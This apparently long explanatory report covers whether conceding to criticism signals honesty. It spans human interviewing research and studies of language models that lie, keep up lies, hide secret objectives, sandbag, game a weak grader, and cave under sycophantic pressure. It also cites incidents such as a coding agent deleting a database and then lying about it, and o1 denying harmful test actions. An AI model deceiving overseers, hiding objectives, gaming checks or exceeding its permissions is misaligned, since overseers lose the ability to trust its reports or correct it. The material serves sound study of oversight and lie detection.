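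One problem is that assessors disagree about what counts as a correction or an expression of doubt. The average reliability of the individual criteria was 0.61, where 1 would be perfect. A related measure was better at distinguishing people who told the truth from people who lied. Those who told the truth were more likely to say that they were unsure of a particular detail, with an effect of 0.67, but this comes from only three studies and 297 statements. Giving a reason for not remembering showed no significant effect in four studies. A handful of small studies can't support a theory based on the difference between these two results.

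Studies of real cases tend to find larger effects than laboratory experiments. In five studies of alleged sexual offences and partner violence, the average effect across criteria was 0.67, compared with 0.25 in the full set. But in real cases researchers often can't establish independently who was lying. Iffland and colleagues point out that researchers may have to rely on a confession, a conviction or even the result of the credibility assessment. If a psychologist's CBCA report helped to convict the defendant, the conviction is poor evidence that CBCA works. *A Meta-Analysis of Field Studies on Criteria-Based Content Analysis* (Sporer, Hauch and colleagues, 2025) included only studies that met strict standards for establishing who was lying, and still found effects much larger than those for most cues to deception. So the laboratory figures may understate how well CBCA works on accounts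 of serious personal events.

Even so, assessors using the method can make many errors. Amado and colleagues cite a study in which made-up accounts of partner violence contained as many as 13 of the criteria. To reject every false account in that study, an assessor would have had to require at least 14, and would then have recognised only 36% of the true ones. CBCA has no official pass mark. Its developers tell assessors to compare a statement with what they would expect from that person, given the person's age, intelligence and way of telling a story.

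That advice would suit the council too. Some engineers correct themselves often, and others prepare so carefully that they rarely need to. An engineer who freely corrects small slips about drainage, but never corrects anything about the east bank, gives more reason for suspicion than one who never corrects anything at all.

It also matters whether liars know what the assessor is looking for. Three studies compared truth tellers with liars the researchers had coached. The effects were −0.44, 0.11 and 0.37, but all three studies were too small to show whether the criteria still worked.

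### How liars respond to evidence

Councillors usually raise an objection and see whether an engineer sticks to the original story, rather than waiting for the engineer to correct it unprompted. Sticking to it is very weak evidence of honesty. *What does consistency reveal about credibility?*, a set of four meta-analyses covering 52 studies and about 4,370 participants, found that liars were as consistent from one statement to the next as truth tellers were (an effect of 0.05, with strong statistical support for no difference). Liars were slightly less consistent within a single statement (an effect of 0.22), but the evidence for that was fragile and came mainly from rare outright contradictions.

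Liars' statements conflicted with the evidence much more often than truth tellers' did. The effect size was 1.38, more than eight times that for unprompted corrections. On the same rough assumptions as in the table, a statement that fits the evidence better than average would raise the probability of honesty from 50% to about 75%. The gap between liars and truth tellers was largest when interviewers revealed their evidence late or a little at a time.

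A liar who hears the evidence first can build a story around it, so interviewers using a technique called the Strategic Use of Evidence withhold it at first. *Interviewing strategically to elicit admissions* explains that the technique assumes innocent suspects tend to talk freely, while guilty ones hold back whatever could incriminate them. For example, an interviewer who has footage of the suspect in a shop asks the suspect to describe the day, then asks which shops they visited, and only then mentions the footage. By then an innocent suspect has probably mentioned the shop, while a guilty one may have left it out or denied being there and now has to explain why.

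The council could do the same with the soil. Suppose it has a survey showing soft clay on the east bank, and the engineer doesn't know the council has it. If a councillor opens the meeting by reading out the survey, a deceptive engineer can say, "Yes, there is some clay, and the design allows for it." If the councillor first asks what the ground is like, the same engineer may say it is firm, which the survey will contradict.

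Many guilty suspects change their account when the evidence contradicts it, which weakens the argument that backing down is too risky for liars. The Shift-of-Strategy approach, an extension of the Strategic Use of Evidence, is designed to encourage such changes. *The shift-of-strategy (SoS) approach* (Luke and Granhag, 2023) describes how interviewers challenge discrepancies between a suspect's statements and the available evidence, without accusing the suspect of lying, to make the suspect more forthcoming. A suspect who sees that holding back isn't working, and who can't tell how much the interviewer knows, may decide that telling more of the truth is the best way to look innocent.

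Hillenbrand's undergraduate thesis *Interviewing Suspects* tested this on people playing guilty suspects, who were told to appear innocent but could choose how. One group had a Shift-of-Strategy interview, and for the other the interviewer withheld the evidence until late in the interview. The Shift-of-Strategy group adjusted their accounts significantly more often and made significantly more admissions. Participants who adapted more also gave more relevant information, and their accounts conflicted less with the evidence. They conceded because it served their aim of looking innocent.

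How the interviewer delivers the challenge also seems to matter. May, Granhag and Tekin (2017), in *Interviewing Suspects in Denial*, had 88 participants carry out a mock crime made up of several actions and then interviewed them as suspects. The experiment compared three ways of using the evidence:

- In the early-disclosure version, the interviewer revealed the evidence at the outset.
- In the confrontational version, the interviewer was businesslike, waited for the suspect's account, and then pointed out where it agreed or conflicted with the evidence, without letting the suspect comment.
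- In the conversational version, the interviewer also waited, but gave the suspect a chance to respond to each point.

The researchers wanted to know which version would get suspects to reveal something the interviewer didn't already know. They concluded that interviewers have to keep suspects talking by not being too confrontational or judgmental. They suggest that the friendlier atmosphere of the conversational version helped, and that suspects in that version overestimated how much the interviewer knew about the critical part of the crime. If so, the suspects revealed information that they wrongly believed the interviewer already had.

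Neither experiment shows how strongly a concession indicates honesty, because all the participants were guilty and a likelihood ratio also requires the concession rate among honest people. Even if 60% of guilty suspects conceded when shown the footage, a concession could still be good evidence of honesty if 95% of innocent suspects conceded too. The experiments do rule out the strict version of the argument, in which a deceiver never backs down.

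### What the overseer already knew

"The soil there is soft" can therefore mean quite different things depending on when the engineer says it. The engineer might mention the clay before anyone else does, or might admit it is there after the councillor has produced the survey, when anyone would be foolish to deny it. CBCA is meant to measure something like the unprompted admission, while the interviewing experiments produce admissions prompted by evidence.

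Some invented figures illustrate how much the difference between honest engineers and deceivers could depend on how a councillor raises the issue. Suppose the clay is a serious problem that any competent engineer who has read the surveys would know about. When the councillor asks an open question about the site, 70% of honest engineers and 15% of deceivers mention the clay. When the councillor starts by showing the survey, 95% of honest engineers and 85% of deceivers accept that the clay is there.

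| What the engineer does | Likelihood ratio | Probability of honesty, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions the clay after an open question | 4.67 | 82% |
| Doesn't mention it after an open question | 0.35 | 26% |
| Accepts it when the survey comes first | 1.12 | 53% |
| Denies it when the survey comes first | 0.33 | 25% |

If the council opened with its best evidence, a useful test would become nearly useless, except in the rare case of an engineer who denies what everybody can see. The council would also be wrong to read too much into silence. Some honest engineers in this example say nothing about the clay because they think the design already deals with it, so the probability falls only to 26%.

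After accepting the survey's finding of clay, an engineer might also volunteer that an old drain, unknown to the councillors, runs under the site and makes the wall more expensive. This seems to be better evidence of honesty because the engineer could have kept quiet. How much better depends on whether the engineer expected the council to find out anyway. An engineer who believes the contractor's first trench will hit the drain loses little by mentioning it now. Similarly, a suspect in the conversational interview revealed new information, apparently because they overestimated what the interviewer knew. Deceivers can also deliberately admit small flaws to make the rest of their case more convincing.

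The council can learn a lot about the site from a concession even if it learns little about the engineer's honesty. If the engineer admits there is a drain, there probably is one, whatever their reason for admitting it. Police interviewers mostly want this sort of information, such as where the stolen goods are, and a suspect doesn't have to become an honest person to provide it.

### Expert witnesses who make concessions

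Courts have long had a practical interest in this question because they regularly have to choose between experts whose work they can't redo. In English civil cases, an expert's duty to the court overrides any duty to the side that pays them. In the *Ikarian Reefer* case in 1993, Mr Justice Cresswell set out experts' duties that courts have relied on ever since. One is that an expert who changes their mind on an important point after the sides have exchanged reports should tell the other side without delay. The current practice direction for experts contains a similar rule.

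The Civil Justice Council's 2014 guidance for experts suggests testing independence by asking whether the expert would have given the same opinion if the other side had given them the same instructions. This closely resembles Yudkowsky's question about whether the conclusion would have been different if the evidence had been. Judges cannot run the Council's test directly, so they look for signs of independence. English judges often explain why they preferred one expert to another, and a common reason is that the preferred expert made proper concessions under cross-examination while the other argued every point like an advocate.

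The word "proper" is important, because an expert who gives way on everything is no use to a court either. It also means that the judge, like the council, has to know which objections deserved a concession. As a partial remedy, a judge can order the experts on each side to meet before the trial and write a joint statement of where they agree and disagree, with reasons. The objections at that meeting come from people who understand the subject, so bad ones are less likely to win a concession and good ones are harder to dismiss.

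It seems that nobody has tested whether experts who concede more are more honest or more often right. Court records can't easily settle this, for the same reason that convictions are a poor check on CBCA: the judge who admired the concession also decided whose account was true. An expert who concedes a point may even look more reasonable partly because the judge already agreed with that point.

A fair test would need cases where the truth was later established independently, for example by digging up a structure's foundations. Researchers could give the original files to experts, hire each expert for one side, and have a barrister cross-examine them with a mixture of good and bad objections. The researchers could then check whether experts who gave way to the good objections and resisted the bad ones were more likely to have reported their real opinion. Until someone does this, judicial praise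 for concessions is weak evidence of how honest experts behave, though it is good evidence of what persuades judges.

### From memories to advice

The witness who says "No, Wednesday" is searching their memory of a real day, and CBCA researchers have a theory of why this produces a less orderly account. Someone inventing a story has no such memory and relies on general knowledge of how such events usually go. An engineer recommending a wall isn't remembering an event. Honest and deceptive engineers can read the same surveys, and both would have to work out an argument from them. So the part of the theory about memory gives no reason to expect honest advice to contain more corrections.

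The part about appearances applies better here, since a deceptive engineer also wants to look competent and certain. But an honest engineer wants that too, because engineers, unlike witnesses to a robbery, have a professional reputation at stake. The gap between honest and deceptive advisors could therefore be even smaller than the modest one in the table.

The participants also differ from advisors. In most of the laboratory work, students or other volunteers lied in a single interview because a researcher asked them to, with little at stake. They had no reputation to protect and no twenty-year relationship with the interviewer. An engineer who lies because of a financial interest in the site has chosen to do so, has probably prepared for questions, and may have persuaded themselves that the east bank isn't so bad. It is hard to know whether these differences make liars concede more or less.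 Higher stakes might make a deceiver less willing to abandon the recommendation, while better preparation would make it easier to concede points gracefully.

The finding about evidence is the strongest in this research and the one the council could most easily use, as long as it is applied to statements that evidence can directly contradict. A suspect's claim to have been at home is such a statement, because footage can contradict it. "The east bank is the best place for a wall" is a judgment about costs, risks and what the town cares about, so no survey can contradict it in the same way. An engineer can honestly defend that judgment even after several of the claims supporting it have been refuted.

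Questions about what the advisor did are much closer to the ones in the experiments. The council could ask the engineer which surveys they read, whether they priced a wall on the west bank, and whether anyone in their family owns land near the river. The engineer knows the answers from experience, and the council can get records beforehand and withhold them until the engineer has replied. With an AI system, the council could use a log of the files it opened in the same way, although studies of human suspects give no reason to assume that a language model would respond to it as a person would.

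## Do language models that lie keep to the lie when questioned?

Some language models repeat a lie almost every time someone questions it, while others drop it at the next question. This depends a lot on why the model lied. It may lie because someone instructed or trained it to, or because a false answer helps with its task even though nobody asked for one. Overseers have most reason to worry about unrequested lies, but researchers know more about instructed and trained ones because they can produce them on demand.

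Calculating the likelihood ratio for a concession requires knowing how often deceivers back down, as well as how often honest advisors do. The council example used an invented rate of 30% for deceivers facing valid criticisms. Experiments on language models provide measured rates, but most used questions such as "Are you sure?", which give an advisor no reason to change its answer.

### Early measurements

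Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *How to Catch an AI Liar*, counted an answer as a lie if it was false and the model got the same question right under ordinary conditions. They told OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to lie, then asked 14 follow-up questions, including "Are you lying?" and "Do you stand by your response?" They asked each question in a fresh copy of the conversation so that one reply could not affect another. GPT-3.5 reaffirmed its lies more than 80% of the time, and more than 90% when it was prompted to write out private reasoning first. Some of this persistence may have been obedience, because several of the study's instructions told the model to stay consistent with its first lie, and at least one of the private-reasoning prompts included an example of defending a lie.

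The clearest result came from fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples. The researchers fine-tuned versions of the older GPT-3 to tell the same sort of lie. A version trained on single questions and answers reaffirmed 47% of its lies. A version trained on two-turn conversations, in which a follow-up question such as "Are you sure?" received an affirmative reply, reaffirmed all of them. The results differed because only the second version had been trained to stand by its answers.

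That difference determines what an overseer can learn by questioning the model. Suppose that an honest model with a correct answer reaffirms it 95% of the time (an invented figure), and that the overseer initially gives the model a 50% chance of being honest. If the possible liar is the version that reaffirms 47% of its lies, a reaffirmation raises the probability of honesty to 67% and a retraction lowers it to 9%. If the possible liar reaffirms every lie, a reaffirmation barely changes the probability, to 49%, and a retraction would prove the model honest. With the first liar, backing down counts against the model, because an honest model has been given no reason to change a correct answer. This is the reverse of the council's test.

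Pacchiardi and colleagues also tried, informally, to talk GPT-3.5 out of its lies. They changed the subject for a few questions, told the model it could stop lying, or discussed whether lying is ever right. Then they repeated the original question or asked whether the model had lied. After being told it could stop or discussing lying, GPT-3.5 often gave the true answer. It never admitted having lied, and lying models could often give a reasonable explanation for contradicting themselves. Like the engineer who says "I hadn't considered the clay layer", such a model gives the overseer the correct fact without revealing that the earlier answer was a lie.

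### Keeping a false story straight

Keeping to a lie is harder when a question builds on it than when someone asks "Are you sure?", which needs only a "yes". In *Compromising Honesty and Harmlessness in Language Models via Deception Attacks*, Vaugrante, Carlon and colleagues (2025) told five models from 2024 to deceive the user throughout a conversation, using 600 trivia, translation and maths questions. After the first lie, they gave the model an unrelated task and then returned to the subject. For trivia, they reworded the original question. For maths and translation, they asked a question that incorporated the false answer, so the model had to work backwards from it.

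OpenAI's o1 told the first lie in 71% of cases when the instruction came from the system prompt, the text a developer uses to set up a model before a user arrives. It refused when the same instruction came from the user. After the first lie, it lied again 91% of the time, and three quarters of its second lies were consistent with the first. It therefore kept up a coherent false story in about 69% of the conversations in which it had told the first lie. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Meta's Llama 3.3 told the first lie more often, in 80% to 99% of cases, but lied again only 7% to 8% of the time. About half of their second lies were consistent with the first.

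Vaugrante and colleagues suggest that Gemini and Llama gave correct second answers because they struggled to recall the instruction to deceive and build on their earlier false answer at the same time. If so, the models lost track of the lie, although their answers look like concessions from outside. More capable models should lose track less often, and o1, which OpenAI built to reason at length before answering, did. Five models are too few to establish a trend, though, and capability is not the only factor. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the researchers also tried, either refused or announced the deception as it answered, in one case giving the correct sum next to the false one.

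### When nobody asked for the lie

The first evidence about lies that models weren't asked to tell came from incidents and test reports. In 2025, Replit's coding agent reportedly deleted a live company database and then lied about it when the user asked. When evaluators at Apollo Research questioned o1 about harmful actions it had taken in their tests, it mostly denied taking them. *Spilling the Beans* (Li, Phuong and Tan, 2025) cites both cases to show why an overseer can't simply trust what a model says under questioning.

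*Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, August 2026) reports a much larger test. Like Ren and colleagues, the researchers looked for answers under pressure that contradicted what a model said when asked neutrally, this time in openly available models. In one scenario, the model spoke for a drug company whose manager preferred to discuss a packaging defect rather than contamination. In another, a chess program faced deletion if it played too well. The researchers then asked the models questions that included "Did you lie?"

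The replies were scored by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen lie gets a higher lie score than a randomly chosen truthful answer. Guessing would score 0.5, and perfect separation would score 1. Qwen3-235B, a large Chinese model, reached 0.98 to 0.99 with simple prompts. Google's smaller Gemma-3-27B ranged from 0.46 to 0.80 depending on the type of lie and the wording of the question, and the smallest models did little better than guessing.

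These scores don't measure how often a model admits to lying. A model that put a 40% chance on having lied after every lie, and a 10% chance after every truthful answer, would score a perfect 1 but still answer "no" every time. An overseer could easily catch its lies by looking at the probabilities, but would learn nothing from the answers alone.

Models of every size were better at judging whether the AI in a transcript had lied than whether they themselves had. Hopkins and colleagues suggest that a model playing a role may stay in character when someone addresses it directly. They also consider that a model may have no access to the cause of its own answer. In one setting, a star marked one option in a multiple-choice question, and models picked starred wrong answers and then justified them without mentioning the star. The researchers labelled this a lie, but the explanation may come from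 a process that has no information about the star's influence. If so, a model that denies lying is mistaken rather than dishonest. Labelling was difficult throughout, and about a quarter of the labels changed when another model, GPT-5, reviewed the candidates with full information.

An indirect question may reveal deception better than "Did you lie?" In *Confidently Deceptive*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) had models rate how likely each of their answers was to be correct and how firmly they could defend it if challenged. In one set of scenarios with conflicting incentives, and with no instruction to say anything false, Qwen3-32B gave deceptive answers 47% of the time and GLM-4.7-Flash 57%. When models were deceptive, they tended to rate their answer higher for defensibility than for likely correctness.

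A low correctness rating identified these unrequested deceptions with an AUROC of up to 0.89, and instructed ones with an AUROC of up to 0.99. The defensibility rating was worse at identifying unrequested deception in both Qwen and GLM, but it predicted persuasiveness well. In 78% of cases, human readers comparing two deceptive answers said they would be more likely to follow the one rated more defensible. So a council might learn more by asking "How likely is it that the soil is firm?" than by asking whether the engineer would defend the claim.

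Asad and colleagues never challenged the answers, so they did not test whether a model that rated its answer as easy to defend would hold firm. Only one of their three instructions to give false answers told the model to report high confidence, which leaves open how often a model would hide its doubts if it had a reason to. The ratings also failed on some models that other researchers had trained to answer falsely whenever a prompt contained a trigger, such as a morning timestamp. Some of those models rated their false answers as very likely to be true. The ratings alone cannot show whether the training had changed what the models treated as true or had led them to give false ratings too.

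Even a clear admission may be a poor guide to what a model will do next. Africa and Pfau (2026), in *Models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are*, describe current models that act abashed when someone catches them overselling their work and then do it again, where a person would be more likely to cover up or get defensive. This is an impression rather than a measurement, though their experiments give it some support. They trained Qwen 2.5 32B either on its own wrong conclusions about whether a man or a woman had written a blog post or on its own right ones. The two kinds of training had almost the same effect on how evasive the model was about subjects censored in China. Evidently, a model can have a habit of making false statements in one area that doesn't carry over to another, so an admission about one of those statements is weak evidence about its honesty elsewhere.

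### Falsehoods that training put there

Chinese developers train their models to avoid certain political subjects or make false statements about them, so researchers can study trained falsehoods that weren't created for an experiment. For *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026), Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues collected 90 questions on subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. Two Qwen3 models often answered falsely but occasionally gave the facts, which shows that the models had the information. After each answer, the researchers asked the model whether it had just said anything inaccurate or biased.

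The larger model, Qwen3-32B, confessed more often after false answers than after true ones, though it also confessed after a good number of true ones. For the smaller model the reverse was true, so a confession from it would be evidence that the original answer was correct. Yet the censored models did not lack the knowledge needed to spot the falsehoods, because they judged the same answers almost as well as an uncensored model did when the researchers presented them as another model's work.

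A language model can keep to a trained falsehood after a user objects to it. When Casademunt and colleagues had Qwen3-32B continue a conversation from a user's objection beginning "No,", its next answer was almost always still censored. Putting 16 unrelated factual questions and answers before the sensitive question was far more effective at getting uncensored answers. Ordinary chat beforehand also helped somewhat, perhaps because the censorship training had less effect in long conversations.

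A model trained to say something false is lying only if it believes otherwise. Training a model to say that the sky is green may change its belief, or may just attach a fixed reply to a question. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, reviewed seven families of models that other researchers had trained to deceive and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. The same doubt applies to the fine-tuned GPT-3 from 2023. Pacchiardi and colleagues argued that it had learned to lie, since it also answered unfamiliar questions falsely, but it could have learned to produce plausible wrong answers without having anything like a belief about what was true.

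Cooney and colleagues built 13 models that lie from two recent Qwen models that write out their reasoning before they reply. Some, for example, treated every user as a woman but denied knowing the user's gender. Others deliberately did badly at maths questions in English. To check that the models held these beliefs, the researchers discarded any answer whose written reasoning showed no clear sign of the belief. Because a model can learn to write such reasoning by rote, they then set tasks outside the training material. One was to translate a sentence into French, where the grammar depends on whether the speaker is a man or a woman. The models with a hidden belief about gender acted on it in 60% of such cases when built from one base model and 78% when built from the other. The maths models reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new maths questions.

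These models had been trained to deny their secrets, so their denials were uninformative. The researchers still asked "Did you lie in the last message?", but they ran a detector on the model's internal activity as it answered yes or no, without using the answer itself. They had trained the detector on conversations in which the same model told the truth, lied and then confessed, or lied and then denied it. The table compares this detector with two older methods. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies and the share of truthful answers identified correctly, so guessing scores 0.50.

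| What the detector uses | Balanced accuracy, instructed lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| Internal activity while answering "Did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Internal activity during the original answer | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Yes-or-no answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

The method in the last row comes from Pacchiardi and colleagues. It involves asking the model a fixed list of questions, some of them nonsense, after a suspected lie and looking for a pattern of answers typical of liars. In 2023 it worked on models and types of lie that had not been used to develop it. It did no better than chance on the trained liars.

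If the "Did you lie?" detector erred equally often on lies and truths, a verdict of "truthful" would raise the probability of honesty from 50% to 81% against instructed liars, but only to 65% against trained ones. Training seems to have made the lies harder to detect, since the detector scored 0.85 when Cooney and colleagues gave untrained models the same secret about gender as an instruction. Another model that read the liars' written reasoning did best, at 0.82, but the researchers had selected for liars whose reasoning revealed their deception. An advisor that kept its intentions out of its written reasoning would be harder to catch.

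### Training models to admit

Developers can also try to make the answer itself more trustworthy. Li and colleagues did this with self-report fine-tuning. They wrote 385 school-level questions, each with a right and a wrong answer. In every training example, GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, answers a question, the user asks whether the answer was true, and the model replies accurately. Each question appears once with the right answer and once with the wrong one, for 770 examples in total.

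The test involved much more serious deception. In four long tasks, the system prompt gave the model a secret objective and told it not to reveal it. In one, the model had to book flights for conference visitors using only American Airlines, even though its tickets cost far more. Before the training, GPT-4.1 denied having a hidden objective whether or not it had one, so the overseer could learn nothing from its denials. Afterwards, it almost always admitted the objective when it had one, and falsely admitted one at most 1% of the time. Its F1 score, which combines the share of hidden objectives found with the share of admissions that were correct, rose from 0 to 0.98.

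Further questions recovered between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task, compared with none before. The result held in three of the four tasks even when the prompt supplied an innocent cover story to use if questioned. The model revealed more when the interview moved from a multiple-choice question to open ones, while opening with "What is your secret objective?" led to more denials. Once the model had admitted something, it tended to stay consistent with the admission, much as other models stay consistent with a lie.

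Two variations on the training help explain why it worked. When Li and colleagues trained the model only on the admissions, and not on the wrong answers that came before them, detection got much worse on two tasks and the model revealed no details on any task. The model learned little from admitting errors that somebody else had placed in the conversation, perhaps because GPT-4.1 already did that reliably.

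In the second variation, they used very hard questions that the model consistently got wrong. Most of the benefit disappeared when they trained the model to call its answers false, but much of it came back when they trained the model to call them true, as it apparently believed. The benefit depended more on matching statements to the model's beliefs, as honesty does, than to the facts.

The results have limits that matter for an overseer. The training made GPT-4.1 more candid but did not improve its behavior, since it pursued hidden objectives as successfully as before. It also obeyed the system prompt less often when a user's instruction conflicted with it (61% of the time, down from 72%), so some of its admissions may have been disobedience. Finally, every hidden objective was written in a prompt that the model could read back, whereas a model might not be able to put into words an objective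 it picked up during training.

Hopkins and colleagues tried to train a model to recognise a wider range of lies by fine-tuning Gemma-3 to answer "Did you lie?" correctly about lies it had told under pressure. Its AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types of lie in the training examples, but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on other types, barely better than asking the untrained model. They concluded that the model had learned the surface features of each situation. For instance, a detector trained on sycophancy may only learn to recognise agreement.

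In December 2025, Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI described a method they call confessions. After answering, the model writes a separate report on whether it followed its instructions, and another model scores the report for accuracy. This score doesn't affect the reward for the answer, so a model that took a forbidden shortcut has nothing to gain by hiding it.

In one experiment, the model learned to fool a weak grader about how many words its lines contained. As the model used this trick more often, the grader caught fewer of the wrong answers, while the share of confessions that admitted the wrong count rose towards 100%. The team did not repeat the run without confession training, so the experiment doesn't show how much of this honesty came from the training. In the broader tests, GPT-5 Thinking confessed quite well before any confession training and only somewhat better after it. When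 the team examined the faulty confessions, they found confusion and ambiguity but no deliberate omissions, either before or after training. The training therefore had little lying to correct in the confessions, and the improvement may have come from more thorough reporting.

Wang and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to report honestly on themselves, then measured honesty in five unrelated settings, three of which used models that researchers had trained to lie. The average honesty rate rose from 27% to 52%. They also tried reserving a marked section of the output for honest statements only, an idea similar to OpenAI's separate report. This method did no better than training the model's ordinary replies to be honest, and models kept telling the same lies in the marked section.

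## What does it mean when a language model gives way?

A language model can back down without having lied or learned anything new. If someone asks "Are you sure?", it may drop a correct answer, even though the question contains no information about the subject. The council's worked example used an invented figure of 20% for how often honest advisors concede to invalid criticisms. In experiments, models with no reason to deceive did so from under 4% to about 60% of the time, depending on the model, the wording of the challenge and how much the model could write before answering again.

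### Counting both kinds of change

Researchers usually measure how readily a model gives way by asking a question with a known answer, recording the model's reply, challenging it without giving a reason, and recording its answer again. The cave rate is the share of right answers that the model gives up for wrong ones, and the correction rate is the share of wrong answers that it replaces with right ones. Many studies of sycophancy report only the cave rate. A model that never changed its answer would look perfect by that measure, even though it would never correct a mistake.

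*Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (Jittham, 2026) looked at agentic settings, where a system works through a task in several rounds and is repeatedly asked to reconsider. Six models judged whether each of 200 hotel reviews was genuine or invented. They changed 4% to 11% of their verdicts when asked "Are you sure? Please reconsider your answer", and 15% to 34% when the user claimed that the opposite verdict was true.

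Jittham calls the user's contradiction "false pressure", but the user contradicted every verdict and so was right whenever the model had been wrong. On average, the models were right in 60.4% of cases before the user contradicted them. They then switched from right to wrong in 19.4% of all cases and from wrong to right in 6.1%, so they abandoned about 32% of their right answers and corrected about 15% of their wrong ones.

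With only two possible verdicts, those changes should have cut accuracy by about 13 points, yet Jittham reports a fall of 6.3. Contradicting the models lowered their accuracy on either figure, but it's unclear by how much. All six models date from 2025 or earlier. People do barely better than chance at spotting invented reviews, so a model has little evidence to use, which partly excuses deferring to a user who sounds sure.

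### When a challenge helps

Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, found that the same challenge can lower or raise a model's accuracy depending on how long the model's reply is allowed to be. Four small open models answered multiple-choice questions from two standard tests, MMLU and the science test ARC-Challenge. The user then wrote, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" In some runs the model could write only 96 tokens (about 70 words) before giving its final answer, and in others 1,024. With short replies, accuracy stayed flat or fell in all three settings that used Qwen3 models, although only one of the drops was statistically significant. In the three Qwen3 settings with long replies, accuracy rose by 3.8 to 5.7 points.

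A simple rule accounts for this. Let *a* be the share of questions the model gets right at first, *k* its cave rate and *c* its correction rate. The challenge costs the model *ak* of its answers and gains it (1 − *a*)*c*, so accuracy changes by

(1 − *a*)*c* − *ak*.

This is positive when *c* is greater than *a*(*c* + *k*), so a challenge helps only if initial accuracy is below *c* / (*c* + *k*).

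Out of 1,000 MMLU questions, Qwen3-4B first answered 660 correctly when it gave long replies. When challenged, it switched to wrong answers on 90 of those (13.6%) and corrected 147 of the other 340 (43.2%), for a net gain of 57 answers, or 5.7 percentage points. The break-even starting accuracy, where gains and losses cancel out, was 43.2 / (43.2 + 13.6), or 76%, and the model started at 66%. With short replies, it started with 658 right, lost 55 and gained 42. The break-even accuracy was then 59%, so the challenge lowered its accuracy by 1.3 points.

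| Model and test | Reply limit (tokens) | Right at first | Cave rate | Correction rate | Break-even accuracy | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 96 | 65.8% | 8.4% | 12.3% | 59% | −1.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 1,024 | 66.0% | 13.6% | 43.2% | 76% | +5.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 96 | 70.2% | 13.0% | 21.8% | 63% | −2.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 1,024 | 70.5% | 12.6% | 43.1% | 77% | +3.8 |
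| Qwen3-4B, ARC | 1,024 | 85.9% | 3.6% | 49.6% | 93% | +3.9 |
| OLMo-2 7B, ARC | 1,024 | 76.6% | 12.8% | 36.8% | 74% | −1.2 |

Longer replies mainly raised the correction rate and changed the cave rate much less. This is probably because a model with room to write works through the question again, so "Are you sure?" acts as a request for a second attempt. With a short reply, the model has to keep or drop its answer with hardly any further reasoning. But uncertainty doesn't explain all the caving. Even with long replies, Qwen3-4B gave up 11.3% of the right answers it had given with at least 90% confidence.

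Lee also found that a model can concede in words without changing its answer. OLMo-2 opened about 80% of its replies with a phrase such as "You're right" or "I apologize", yet with long replies it gave up only 20% of its right answers on MMLU. A council that took the apology as a change of recommendation would misread such an advisor most of the time. It would do better to ask for the recommendation again and compare the two.

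Larger models seem to correct themselves more often when challenged. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, put trivia questions to eight models with between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. They then objected to the answers in ways that ranged from plain doubt to expressions of disappointment. The smallest Qwen model abandoned 17.9% of its right answers and corrected 3.6% of its wrong ones. The largest abandoned 15.1% of its right answers and corrected 22.9% of its wrong ones.

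Aamir and Bin Adil describe an objection as roughly neutral for models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, because these models abandon right answers and correct wrong ones at about the same rate. By Lee's rule, equal rates are neutral only for a model that gets half the questions right. Their 7-billion-parameter Qwen model answered at least 61% correctly, above its break-even accuracy of 51%, so the objections would still have lowered its accuracy. The correction rates are also uncertain, because they rest on only 120 to 224 exchanges per model, all about answers that a cruder check had at first marked as right.

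### The objection and the answer it proposes

Most real critics say more than "Are you sure?" and often propose their own answer. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) separated the objection from the proposed answer. The model Qwen2.5-7B answered 200 trivia questions, getting 119 right and 81 wrong. Tran then continued the same conversations with different second messages from the user.

| The user's second message | Wrong answers repaired (of 81) | Right answers lost (of 119) |
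|---|---|---|
| Asks for the answer again | 0 | 5 |
| Says only that the answer is wrong | 12 | 71 |
| States the correct answer | 57 | 10 |
| Objects and states the correct answer | 65 | 15 |
| States a plausible wrong answer | 1 | 77 |
| Objects and states a plausible wrong answer | 0 | 30 |

The bare objection made the model drop 60% of its right answers and repaired only 15% of its wrong ones. Tran's messages mostly asked for brief answers, so this fits Lee's result for short replies. (Most of the 15 losses in the fourth row came from the automatic scoring, which had already marked some differently worded answers as right or wrong by mistake.)

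When the user only stated an answer, the model adopted it in 70% of cases where it was right. Where it was wrong, the model abandoned its own right answer for that or another error in 65% of cases. Such agreement is almost no evidence that the user was correct, so a councillor who says "surely the west bank is better" and hears the advisor agree may have learned little about which bank is better. Adding an explicit objection made the model more selective, for reasons that are unclear. It then accepted 80% of the user's right answers and gave up 25% of its own.

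Some mistakes persisted unless the model was given the answer. When Tran asked the model the 81 wrongly answered questions again in a fresh conversation, it got none of them right. Stating the correct answer later in the original conversation corrected 75% to 95% of the mistakes, depending on the phrasing. Tran also showed four models a single sentence from a reference document. Sentences that contained the answer corrected 67% to 76% of the persistent mistakes, while those that didn't corrected at most 12%. Some of the sentences without the answer may not have helped anyone. Still, critics usually give a reason to doubt a plan without supplying the right plan, and models of this size made little use of such hints.

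### A wish to please, or too much weight on what others say

One explanation for giving way is that models learn to please users because developers train them on human ratings, and people give higher ratings to answers that agree with them. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that this puts too much emphasis on the user. In their view, models revise their answers in response to anything that enters the conversation, which is usually useful, and become sycophantic when they give an unsupported claim too much weight.

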